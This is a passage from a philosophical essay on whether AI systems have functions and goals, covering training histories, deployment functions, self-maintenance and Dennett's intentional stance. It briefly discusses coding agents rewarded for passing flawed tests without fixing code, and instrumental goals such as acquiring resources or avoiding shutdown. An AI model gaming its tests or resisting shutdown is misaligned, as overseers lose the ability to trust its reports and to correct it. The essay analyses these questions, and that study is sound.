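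Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a language model's proximate function, which is predicting the next word, from the ultimate functions it serves by doing so. They look for functions that concern the world outside the text, because an internal state can misrepresent the world only if it is supposed to fit it. They trace one such function to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers by criteria that usually include truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then makes highly ranked answers more likely. They argue that a model trained this way has the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure even if it is a very probable continuation of the text.

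Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that this gives too much importance to a marginal procedure. Language models owe most of their abilities to the first stage of training, and GPT-3 was already impressive before anyone fine-tuned it, so it would be odd if the short final stage determined whether a model's states are about the world. But on an etiological theory, even a small change can matter to a thing's function, as adding colours to Play-Doh did. A more serious difficulty is that the people who rank answers reward what they believe or like. The training history therefore fits the function "produce answers that raters approve of" at least as well as "produce true answers", and the two functions differ whenever a rater is wrong.

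They also suggest, more tentatively, that examples in a prompt can give a model a temporary function. In one experiment, the prompt paired some colour words with numerical colour codes, and GPT-3 then supplied codes for other colours. The right answer depends on the colours, but it is less clear that the model's history is what makes it right. No feedback has preserved anything in the model, so the examples work more like an instruction, and whoever wrote them seems to set the standard for a right answer.

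Even the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word, may produce parts whose function is to track the world. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model to predict the words of a physics textbook, so training for prediction can select for the ability to track physical facts. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but a heart, an eye and a kidney each have the function of making their particular contribution to that result. A part of a network likewise has the function of doing whatever it did to help the network predict the next word.

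For example, Li and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. It learned to produce legal moves. They then trained separate programs, called probes, to work out the state of each square from the model's activations. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time, and when the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. Keeping track of the board lowered the prediction error, so it is plausibly an etiological function of those activations.

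Grindrod imagines a model trained on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. The model would learn to predict the next word just as well as one trained on a real language, so training for prediction does not by itself connect a model with the world. But when the words refer to nothing, there is nothing for any part of the model to track, whereas a model trained on records of Othello games can track the board. Whether training for prediction gives a model functions that concern the world therefore depends on what produced the text.

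It is harder to say exactly which function a part has. Toads snap at small, dark, moving objects, and this helped their ancestors because such objects were often flies. The history fits "detect flies" and "detect small, dark, moving objects" equally well. Goldstein and Levinstein report Neander's view that the toad's perceptual state represents the latter, but other philosophers think it represents flies. For Othello-GPT, the candidates are the state of the board and a summary of past moves that determines which moves can come next. The two always correspond in legal play, so we cannot use the training history to choose between them.

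Some critics think this approach is wrong for language models. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, argues that explaining meaning by selected functions became credible through its application to animals that feed and flee, and loses that credibility when applied to systems selected for linguistic adequacy. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) calls the approach influential but proposes an alternative. Both papers are about what a model's internal states mean. A part could have an etiological function without meaning anything, as a kidney does, so these criticisms don't challenge the more modest claim that training gives a system functions.

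The etiological account offers a way to decide whether Claude 3.5 Haiku malfunctioned when it attributed an invented paper to a real researcher. In the first stage of training, a plausible guess at a title is often the best available prediction, so the model was arguably doing what it had been selected to do at that stage. If later training penalised made-up references and adjusted the relevant features accordingly, then those features now have the function of preventing such references, and they malfunctioned. To decide between these descriptions, one would have to know how each stage of training affected the features, as well as how they are wired now.

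### A bird that learns to eat red pellets

None of this shows that a model has goals. A heart can do well or badly by the standard that its history sets, but it isn't trying to do anything. The most developed attempt to get from histories to goals starts with Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought and that only learning can put thought in charge. In Butlin's summary, an output of type B is an action when it comes about through the following arrangement:

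1. The system has internal states of type R, which are correlated with a feature E of the environment.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

Dretske's conditions fit a bird that learns to eat red pellets. When a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a particular state. If the bird pecks and the pellet tastes good, a connection forms between that state and pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are in view, so what the state indicates helps explain why the bird now pecks.

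A thermostat has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, presumably has a state that correlates with the season. Neither is an agent on Dretske's view, because the connection came from design or evolution rather than learning. Daniel Dennett asked why that difference should matter. Butlin suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it, but mostly grants Dretske the point. This is a large concession, since it seems to deny goals to an insect that hunts entirely by instinct.

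Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by supervised learning to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It developed activation patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda", and training gave them this effect because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. It classifies pictures one at a time, and its answer to one doesn't affect which picture comes next.

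### Rewards that come later

Butlin contrasts AlexNet with a system that learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning and reached human-level performance in 2015. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen and the game score, and its outputs were joystick moves. Nobody told it which move was right. It also had to deal with the effects of its own moves, since each one helped determine what appeared on the screen next. A move that earns nothing now may be the only way to reach a place with many points.

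The system handled this by estimating a value for each action in each situation, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), which stands for the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After every move it corrected the estimate in the direction of the temporal-difference error:

*R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

*R* is the reward just received, *s′* is the new situation, and *a′* is the action there with the highest estimate. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula compares the old estimate with a slightly better-informed one, the actual reward plus the estimated value of what can come next.

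Suppose a game starts in a hall with two doors. The right door gives 1 point and ends the game. The left door gives nothing and leads to a passage, where going forward gives 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each correction moves an estimate by half the error.

In the first game the system happens to go left and then forward. The error for the left door is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate doesn't change. Nothing comes after going forward, so the error for that action is 10 − 0 = 10 and its estimate rises to 5. In the second game the system goes left again. The best action in the passage now has an estimate of 5, so the error for the left door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25, although that door has never itself given a point. If the system tries the right door in the third game, the error is 1 and the estimate rises to 0.5. The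 left door's higher estimate now gives the system reason to choose it. With more practice the estimates approach 9 for the left door and 1 for the right.

The system has learned to go left because doing so makes it possible to score the 10 points later. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and treats it as what distinguishes agents from other systems. On this view, an agent produces some of its outputs selectively as a result of learning. That learning must be sensitive to how outputs change later inputs, and it must serve to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode. AlexNet's parts have functions, but the system has no goal, because its training was not sensitive to how its outputs changed later inputs. The Atari player has both functions and a goal, because one can explain its outputs by what they contribute to its total reward.

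Butlin counts a system as an agent whether it learns a model of its environment and uses it to look several steps ahead or simply averages the total reward that followed each action in many past games. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, even though researchers study this as a reinforcement learning problem, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the program will face next. A planner that receives a complete map from its programmer is not an agent either, because it hasn't learned anything.

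### The copy that has no goal

Engineers often stop training a system before they put it to use. Butlin thinks the frozen system is still an agent, because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning, just as a heart keeps its function without further selection. But tying goals to history has the awkward consequence that a network can behave exactly like an agent without being one. Suppose engineers record what the Atari player does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. The copy might even end up with identical weights. Butlin holds that it is not an agent, because its training compared each output with a correct answer and was unaffected by what the output led to. The value of going left explains why the copy goes left only by explaining why the Atari player did so in the training data.

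Nagel's behavioural account implies the opposite. Both networks would adjust to the same obstacles in the same way, so both would have the same goal. In practice, imitators often go wrong once a small mistake takes them into situations their training examples did not cover, and behavioural tests would then reveal a difference. If the copy is perfect, the two networks differ only in their histories. Those histories matter for explaining why a network goes left, though not for predicting what it will do next, and it isn't obvious that they should decide whether it has a goal. The copy goes left because something learned that going left brings good results, but Butlin requires the copy itself to have learned this.

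Etiological theorists are familiar with this sort of consequence from the case of Swampman, an exact replica of a living adult that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent. Most people find this harder to believe than the claim that Swampman's heart has no function.

### Language models with a mixed history

On Butlin's view, a language model that has only learned to predict text is not an agent, because its outputs during training did not affect its later inputs. When people later use it to write a paragraph, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so it would be useful to choose words for what they lead to, but the model was never trained to do this. It is much like the copy of the Atari player, since it has learned to continue texts by people who were often choosing their words for a purpose.

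Whether a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback is an agent on Butlin's account depends on how its answers are divided into outputs. In this training, the model writes an answer, and the whole answer gets a score. If each word is a separate output, the training meets Butlin's conditions, since early words change the text the model responds to later, and training can favour an opening sentence because of the good answer it leads to. If the whole answer is one output, the training is more like a row of slot machines, since the model answers one question and then faces an unrelated one. Butlin takes the second approach to translation programs that compare whole sentences before choosing one, and concludes that they are not agents. The account does not settle which approach applies to chatbots.

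The case is clearer for models that learn by reinforcement over many steps in an environment outside their own text. Developers now train language models this way to repair software. A model might read some files, run a test, see an error message and try something else, and receive a reward only at the end if the tests pass. Reading the right file brings no immediate reward, but training makes the model more likely to read it because of what that enables the model to do later, as with the left door. These models are agents by Butlin's criteria, and to the extent that this training explains what they do, their goals are as real as those of the Atari player.

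The account is less definite about what the goal is. In training, the model was rewarded for passing the tests, and passing them usually coincided with repairing the software. "Get reward", "pass the tests" and "repair the software" all fit this history, as flies and small, dark, moving objects both fit the toad's history. If the tests are badly written, a model can pass them without repairing anything, and training may have rewarded it for doing so.

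## Purposes from designers and users, and purposes of a thing's own

We can look for an AI system's purposes in its training, but the people who build, sell and use it are a more obvious source. Nobody has to study how a kettle came into existence to know what it is for. On the simplest view, an AI system is likewise for whatever people want it to do, and it has no other purposes.

### Two sundials

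Cummins denied that functions explain why organs are present, but he made an exception for artifacts. If someone asks why a sundial has a gnomon, the upright piece, a good answer is that it casts a shadow on the dial and so shows the time. This answer works because it gives the reason of the person who put the gnomon there, who believed it would cast a useful shadow and acted on that belief. Strictly, the cause is the belief rather than the shadow, since the gnomon would still be there for the same reason if the sky had been cloudy ever since.

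In Cummins's altered version of the story, a large fragment of stone fell onto a mosaic of the zodiac when an ancient building collapsed. It stuck there, and local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Casting a shadow is now the fragment's function, because regular use can give a thing a function, as when someone always sharpens knives on a particular stone. But nobody put the fragment there, so it is not there because it casts a shadow.

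People's purposes can determine what a thing is for without explaining why it is there. With a whole AI system, they usually do both. A company trains and releases a coding assistant because it believes programmers will pay for one, and programmers use it to write code. But people's purposes don't explain why parts such as the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are there, since no engineer put them in to copy names. If such parts have functions that come from people, those functions must come from how people use the whole system.

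### Deployment functions

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* develops this idea. The programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's conference, ESPP (2026), lists its author as the philosopher Iwan Williams, who proposes two definitions:

1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to a deployment function of the system.

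A chatbot that a company runs to answer factual questions therefore has the function of answering them, even if it was trained only to predict the next word. The second definition doesn't require anyone to know that the component exists. This is Williams's reply to Hurshman, who had argued that engineers' intentions cannot give functions to parts they have no beliefs about. Williams's example is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and Williams holds that this was enough to give the minerals the function of forming the plates.

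Deployment functions also allow for malfunction, which causal-role functions do not. The chatbot is supposed to answer correctly because people use it for that, so a component malfunctions when it doesn't make its usual contribution to correct answers. This applies to Claude 3.5 Haiku's invented reference, whatever the details of the model's training. If people use the model to get accurate information, the features that respond to familiar names malfunctioned when they allowed it to guess.

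Williams argues that explaining a component by its effect on the tasks people now use the model for suits interpretability research better than explaining it by its training history. Researchers look inside models to predict failures, correct bad behaviour and build systems that serve people better. This is a fair description of most interpretability research, but it fits less well where the training history is the subject, as in the study of the small network that first memorised clock arithmetic and later learned a general method.

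Taken literally, the second definition has the same trouble with malfunction as Cummins's. A component that never does F contributes nothing by doing F, so it has no function to fail at. The definition needs something like Williams's phrase "characteristic contribution". A component can then count as malfunctioning if it carries the right information for most questions and the wrong information for a few. So can a component damaged in a single copy of a model, because one can compare it with the same component in the other copies. A part that has never done anything useful in any copy would count as useless rather than malfunctioning, which is probably acceptable to an engineer.

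Lucky contributions are harder to deal with. Nahas, who also thinks that functions are contributions to somebody's goal, compares two soldiers, one saved by a helmet and the other by a Bible that happens to be in the bullet's path. The helmet has the function of stopping bullets because the soldier wears it to stay alive, but the Bible doesn't have that function because the other soldier wasn't carrying it for that reason. Williams's definition seems to give both objects the function.

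Nahas's test gives a plausible result for the concrete. If the Romans kept to a recipe because harbours built with it lasted, their goal explains why the minerals were there, even though they knew nothing about minerals. If they used the ingredients only because they were cheap, the minerals helped by luck, as the Bible did. But applying the test to a neural network requires asking why a component is there, and the answer lies in its training. Williams wants component functions to be independent of training history. That is possible only if lucky contributions also count as functions, and it seems wrong to say that a component is *supposed* to make a contribution it makes by luck.

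### Whose purpose, and which one

Nahas thinks it is a mistake to ask what a thing is for without saying for whom and in what activity. A screwdriver has one function for someone driving a screw and another for someone prising open a tin of paint. Designers have no special authority to decide what a thing is for. People ask about the designer's intentions because the designer usually knows best what a complicated machine can do.

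The purpose of a model's parts can depend on who is using the model. Some neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produce harmful medical advice. For nearly all users, that is not the neurons' purpose, but it is for someone who sets the model up to obtain such advice.

Appealing to the purposes of designers and users helps less when those people have no definite purpose. Fumagalli and Ferrario (2025), in *Leveraging teleological explanation to support general-purpose AI assessment*, observe that "general purpose" sometimes means having unclear purposes, which makes it hard to set standards for how a system should work. They propose using teleological explanation to make the purposes explicit, so that people can use them to assess and compare systems.

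A purpose can be general without being vague. An ordinary computer's function is to run whatever program it receives, and an engineer can tell when it fails because the program specifies each step. A request to a chatbot specifies much less. If the chatbot makes up a book, it has failed a librarian who wanted a reading list, but it may have done what a novelist wanted for a character's bookshelf. "Help with whatever the user asks" is a real purpose, but it gives no standard for judging an answer until someone makes a request, and sometimes the request doesn't give one either.

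### Human goals behind the machine's goals

The purposes discussed so far belong to people, but an AI agent also seems to pursue goals. In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa accepts that it does but argues that these goals still come from people. Popa adopts a modest account of agency, in which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and acts in them by itself according to some goal or norm. An AI system can meet these conditions. It may even set goals for itself, but Popa treats these as sub-goals that help achieve what the designers wanted.

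Popa's example is a program that monitors a person's mental health. When the information is ambiguous, the program overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the person accordingly. Popa argues that the workings of the software cannot fully explain this caution. It makes sense because the designers' overall goal is to encourage people to seek help. If the program fails a patient, the designers are responsible, and perhaps also the medical professionals who judged it suitable, but the software is not.

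Whether the designers' goal explains the caution depends on where the caution came from. If they chose it, their goal explains it, as with the gnomon. If training happened to produce it and nobody noticed, the caution is more like the fallen stone, which serves a purpose but isn't there because of it. Popa's conclusion about responsibility holds in both cases, because people can be responsible for what they neglected to check. For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't require every goal of an AI system to be a human one.

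Popa applies the argument even to artificial organisms that reproduce. Scientists might let them breed because it costs less than making each generation from scratch, and then the goals of the research project would explain why the offspring exist. But a dairy farmer's plans explain why a calf exists, and the calf still looks for milk for its own purposes. So a thing can exist because of a human purpose and still have purposes of its own. Treating the calf and the artificial organism differently requires some other difference between them. The most likely candidate is what Popa calls constitutive autonomy, a system's maintenance of itself, which Popa sets aside to concentrate on behaviour.

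### A tree and a watch

Immanuel Kant made self-maintenance central in his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Watches and trees both have parts that suit the whole. One wheel of a watch moves another but doesn't produce it, and a watch can't replace a missing wheel. A tree makes its own leaves out of material it takes in, and the leaves help to feed the tree. Kant called such a thing a natural purpose and described it as both cause and effect of itself. He thought human beings have to think of organisms this way to investigate them, but he did not conclude that trees really have purposes. In his view, the idea gives us no definite knowledge of what organisms are like in themselves.

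Modern organisational accounts draw the stronger conclusion. Nahas describes a leading version, by Matteo Mossio and others, which begins with constraints. A constraint channels a process while changing little itself during that process. For example, the cylinder of a car engine makes burning fuel push a piston instead of merely heating the air. Blood vessels are also constraints, because they direct the flow of blood and barely change over an hour. They wear over years, and the body's cells repair them using oxygen that the blood delivers.

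An engine differs from the body in this respect because it does not make or mend its cylinders. These philosophers say that a set of constraints has closure if each constraint depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. The system still needs energy and matter from outside, but it exists partly because of what it does. On this account, that gives it a purpose of its own, which is to go on existing. A heart's function is its contribution to that purpose, so the standard that a diseased heart fails to meet comes from the organism itself rather than from a maker or a history of selection.

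*A Matter of Time* (2026) uses closure to separate agents from systems that are merely stable. Feedback alone does not make a system an agent, because an observer or designer may have assigned its apparent goal. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees but does nothing to keep itself in working order. The paper argues that today's machines still depend mostly on people for their repair, their goals and the meaning of their output. It presents this as a fact about machines built so far and does not claim that only biological material could do better.

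### Salmon, waiters and borrowed rocks

Nahas agrees that organisms have purposes of their own and artifacts do not, but thinks closure is a poor account of those purposes. On that account, an organism has only one goal, to continue existing. Play may promote survival in the long run, but smoking doesn't, and neither does a salmon's fatal journey upriver to breed. Some defenders reply that a habit is also a self-sustaining loop, whose purpose is to keep itself going. But then the goal of waving to a waiter would be to stay able to wave, when the obvious goal is to get the waiter's attention.

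The account also has difficulty with simple tools. Someone who uses a rock as a hammer gives it a function, but hammering may wear the rock away. In that case, the rock's function can't be the effect that keeps it in existence.

Nahas proposes instead that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life through many goal-directed activities that fit together over its lifetime. Tools get their functions from the part they play in these activities. This account handles the rock and the waiter better, but it is less clear which systems it excludes. An AI agent might carry out many coordinated activities over a long period, and one would need a reason to deny that this is a way of life.

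Nahas bases the contrast with machines partly on the work of the French philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who in a lecture first given in 1947 described machines as extensions of the human body, like additional organs. Canguilhem pointed out that machines need people to watch over and maintain them. He also thought that a machine's purpose is rigid, so one kind of machine cannot take over the work of another, whereas an organism can use the same organ for several purposes. The point about maintenance still holds, but the one about rigidity is now much less convincing, because a single language model can translate a letter and then repair a program without any change to its weights. The distinction therefore has to depend mainly on self-maintenance.

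### Machines that maintain themselves

Some software already repairs itself, in a sense. When researchers remove an attention head from GPT-2, other parts may compensate, but nothing rebuilds the missing head. A program that restores damaged files from a backup does rebuild something, though it relies on chips and a power supply that it doesn't maintain.

*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), a position paper, makes the more ambitious claim that people can configure an AI agent for autopoiesis, the biologist Humberto Maturana's term for a system's continual production of itself. The agent would maintain its own boundary and have lasting goals as well as the temporary tasks that others assign to it. The paper proposes this design but does not show that a working system achieves closure. Rewriting its own files and settings would not give an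 agent closure, because it does not make its chips. Organisms also depend on outside supplies, but they make the parts that do their work.

An agent that earned money and paid for its own servers would exist partly because of what it does. That alone would not set it apart from a chatbot, which stays in service because customers pay for it. Nahas discusses a similar case, that of knives, which continue to exist as a kind because people find them useful. In that case the self-maintaining system is the society, and the knives serve it somewhat as organs serve a body. The chatbot is in much the same position. The earning agent would be closer to having a purpose of its own if it changed what it does whenever it was at risk of being unable to pay for its servers, but people would still be making and replacing its hardware.

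A colony of robots that mined metal, made chips and rebuilt its own power plant would be a much clearer case. It could meet the definition of closure even if engineers had designed every part. On the organisational account it would have a purpose of its own, while on Popa's it would still be pursuing the goals of a research project. The organisational account is more plausible here, because the colony would carry on even if the engineers died and everyone forgot the project. The project would explain how the colony began but very little about what kept it going.

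### Ends that nobody intended

Machines can seem to have purposes of their own when they do things that nobody wanted. Researchers worry especially about instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which would help a system achieve almost any other goal. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues that a system can pursue such goals without having intrinsic ends. For Aristotle, a natural thing, unlike an artifact, contains a source of its own characteristic changes. A wooden bed burns because it is wood, not because it is a bed. Fourie classes AI systems as artifacts, whose ends are imposed by people through design, training and deployment and may conflict.

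Fourie describes two ways in which unintended behaviour can arise. The first is what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, where an end requires certain things, as a house requires bricks and beams. If people reward a system for planning far ahead and then run it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to achieve the end they gave it, though nobody asked it to. The second is accident, as when a man goes to market for vegetables and happens to meet a debtor who repays him. Similarly, a system's training, an unusual request and some feature of the computers it runs on may combine to produce behaviour that looks purposeful although nothing was aiming at it.

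Fourie concludes that developers should manage instrumental goals, for example by reducing how far ahead a system plans, rather than expect to remove them like bugs.

This is a good reason not to infer a hidden purpose from every surprising behavior. However, "necessary" is often too strong. More computing power may be useful for a task that the system could also complete by working more slowly, so the imposed end doesn't determine the means, as in the earlier problem of functional equivalents.

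The comparison with the house also leaves out the builder. A house requires bricks, but they reach the site because a builder who wants to finish the house gets them. Hypothetical necessity concerns what an end requires, and something else has to explain how that requirement is met. If an AI agent acquires more computing power because its task requires it, and looks for another supplier when the first one refuses, it is doing what the builder does. People may have imposed the end, as an employer does on a builder, but the agent chooses the means, which a bed does not do.

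### Whether derived purposes are real

A purpose can be derived from people and still be real. A banknote is worth ten pounds only because people treat it that way, but it really is worth ten pounds, and someone who takes it for a five-pound note is mistaken. Deployment functions are real in the same way. There are facts about what people use a system for and which parts contribute to that use, and researchers can get them wrong.

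Daniel Dennett defends derived purposes more boldly, because he thinks that ours are derived too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) stands by his suggestion that human beings are survival machines for their genes, a description he takes from Richard Dawkins, and notes that philosophers readily dismissed it even though the biology behind it is uncontroversial. If natural selection designed us, our purposes derive from it much as a vending machine's derive from its makers. In that case, we have real purposes only if derived purposes can be real.

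Critics reply that natural selection has no purposes to pass on. They are right, and so was Nagel when he denied that selection is literally an agent. Dennett therefore has not shown that our purposes are derived in the way a machine's are. But human purposes came from a process that had none, and few people think this makes them unreal. It is hard to see why a machine's purposes should be less real because they came from engineers, who do have purposes.

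Whether a machine can have a goal *of its own* depends on what the phrase means. It may mean that the goal now directs the machine's behaviour from within, whoever chose it. A courier whose employer tells them to deliver a parcel has a goal in this sense, and will keep looking for the address even if the employer forgets about the parcel. A coding agent halfway through a repair can also have one, even though it has a designer, since designers often try to build agents that have such goals.

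The phrase may also mean that reaching the goal matters to the machine, which is close to the benefit that Bedau thought goals require. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas discusses, made a related objection to comparing a machine that overcorrects with the patient whose hand swings as it brings a glass to the mouth. The patient wants a drink, so the tremor is a failure for the patient, whereas the machine's swings are a failure only for the people who wanted it to steer straight. Neither Popa's account nor the idea of deployment functions gives a reason to think that a coding agent is better off when its tests pass. Organisational accounts offer a criterion for when things can go well or badly for a system itself. Current AI systems do not meet it, but the robot colony might, regardless of what its engineers had built it to do.

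## Goals as the description that best predicts behaviour

People who use a coding agent assume that it is trying to fix the program and work out what something with that goal would do next. They seldom ask whether fixing the program would be good for the agent. Daniel Dennett thought that if assuming a goal predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really has that goal, regardless of its history or what its makers intended.

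### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three stances from which to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to the thing's material. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring, for example, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

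The intentional stance works well on chess computers. A player who assumes that the machine wants to keep its rook can predict that it will not take a knight if doing so would lose the rook. Even when the stance doesn't single out one move, it narrows the choice, since a typical position allows many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones.

The intentional stance often lets us make predictions about people, animals and computers that we have no other practical way of making. Dennett argues that it gives us no new predictions about a lectern. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, and correctly predict that it will stay where it is. But we already knew it would, and invented the belief and desire to match.

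That reply seems to make goals depend on the abilities of whoever is predicting. Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict everything people do by tracking particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so from their point of view people might seem to have no beliefs or goals. In Dennett's response, the Martians watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Countless other movements by other people would have had the same effect on the market, because they too would have been orders for 500 shares. Dennett thinks that Martians who did not notice this would have missed a pattern that exists whether or not anyone uses it. People can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

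### Chess in a world of dots

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list of the data, even if nobody has found that description. He considers pictures of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, apart from some random errors. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the alternation and then listing the exceptions takes fewer, but as errors become more common the list of exceptions grows, until the description saves nothing.

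Dennett's most useful example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it was, and every other cell goes off. Some small groups of cells travel across the grid, and in principle one could combine such groups into a computer that plays chess, using roughly ten trillion cells. One could predict what the computer will do by applying the rule to every cell at each step, or by working out the best move for it to play. The second method takes far less work, but it fails when the program plays badly.

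Dennett's example also applies to neural networks. Even when a network's weights describe it completely, a description of it in terms of goals can also be true.

Dennett's realism about goals is mild, though. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain. Dennett requires only a pattern in behaviour, and he accepts that two patterns can fit the same person. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who have different theories of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both predict her behaviour well and treat their failures as noise, but they may disagree even about whether she will kill herself. If neither theory does better over the long run, and neither can be improved by studying its failures, Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about which is right.

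The same could happen with an agent that goes to the coin in small mazes and to the corner in large ones. One observer might say that it wants the coin but gets confused in large mazes, and another that it wants the corner but coins distract it when they are near. A third could describe both habits and predict better than either, but would need a longer description. For Dennett, the choice between simplicity and accuracy depends on the predictor's needs.

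### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The measure scores a system relative to a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes. The better one can predict the system's choices by assuming that it is optimising this function, the more goal-directed it is with respect to the function.

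Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or its right, each equally likely. The mouse can see where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The calculation has four steps:

1. Model the causes. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Choose a possible goal, here a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
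3. Work out what behaviour the goal predicts. Real mice make mistakes, so the method considers every level of success. For each level, it takes the most random behaviour that would achieve it, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse.
4. Find the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does, and compare its predictions with those of pure chance.

In symbols, the score of a system that behaves according to π, relative to a utility function *U*, is

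MEG(π, *U*) = max E[ Σ ( log *p*(*d* | *s*) − log (1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is a choice, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. *p* is the probability of that choice under one of the predictions from step 3. The sum covers all the system's decisions, E averages over what the system actually does, and "max" selects the prediction with the highest score.

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 90% of the time. The best prediction gives probability 0.9 to the cheese and 0.1 to the other side. The base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are −0.15 and −3.32, and their average, weighted by how often each move occurs, is −0.47. A coin toss gives each move a probability of one half, whose logarithm is −1. The difference is 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which express the same result as a smaller number, in nats.

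| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score in nats | Score in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 |

One can read the score as the strength of the evidence that the behaviour is not due to chance. If a mouse always moves towards the cheese, the hypothesis that it seeks cheese makes each move twice as likely as chance does, so each move adds one bit to the score. After ten such moves the score is ten bits, and the hypothesis makes the whole series 1,024 times as likely as chance does.

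A mouse that goes the wrong way 90% of the time also scores 0.53 bits, because avoiding cheese that reliably is not due to chance either. The paper suggests adding a minus sign to the score when behaviour does worse than chance. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, since they only express which outcomes are better and by how much relative to one another.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents in a small windy grid with a cliff along one edge. They enlarged the target from one square to four and scored the best possible behaviour at each size. Measured against the reward they had set, the score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. When an algorithm instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest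 target squares, so a narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the one the researchers had set. On a strictly predictive view, the narrower goal is the better candidate for the agent's actual goal.

### What chance leaves out

Predicting behaviour better than chance is a low standard. If one models the movement of a ball in a bowl as a series of choices between up and down, the ball gets the highest possible score for trying to reach the bottom. Dennett could say that the ball is like the lectern, because simple physics predicts it just as easily. The formula can't take this into account because it compares the goal only with random behaviour. The paper mentions an earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues that is closer to what Dennett needs, since it compares the hypothesis that a system is an agent with the hypothesis that it is "just a device".

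The score also depends on which outcomes researchers measure. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score relative to its own actions, because researchers can invent a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. A language model that did this would count as aiming at exactly the text it writes, whatever that text is. To avoid this, researchers have to measure outcomes beyond the actions themselves. If they leave out the outcome that the system really pursues, the score may be low, so a low score is not good evidence that the system has no goal.

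If a system's choices affect an outcome only through an earlier state, the system scores at least as high for that state as for the outcome. For example, a mouse that can get its cheese only by reaching a certain square is at least as goal-directed towards the square as towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues see this as an advantage, because one can find evidence of a goal for next week in what the system does to bring about tomorrow's state. But for the same reason, the score cannot identify the square as the means and the cheese as the end, which someone would have to test by moving the cheese.

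### A maze with no cheese

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their first example is a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as seeking cheese. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything the agent cannot influence.

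By contrast, MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero on the formal measure for any utility function it cannot affect. Every way of behaving then achieves the same expected utility, so the hypothesis that the system is pursuing that function predicts only the most random behaviour, and therefore does no better than chance.

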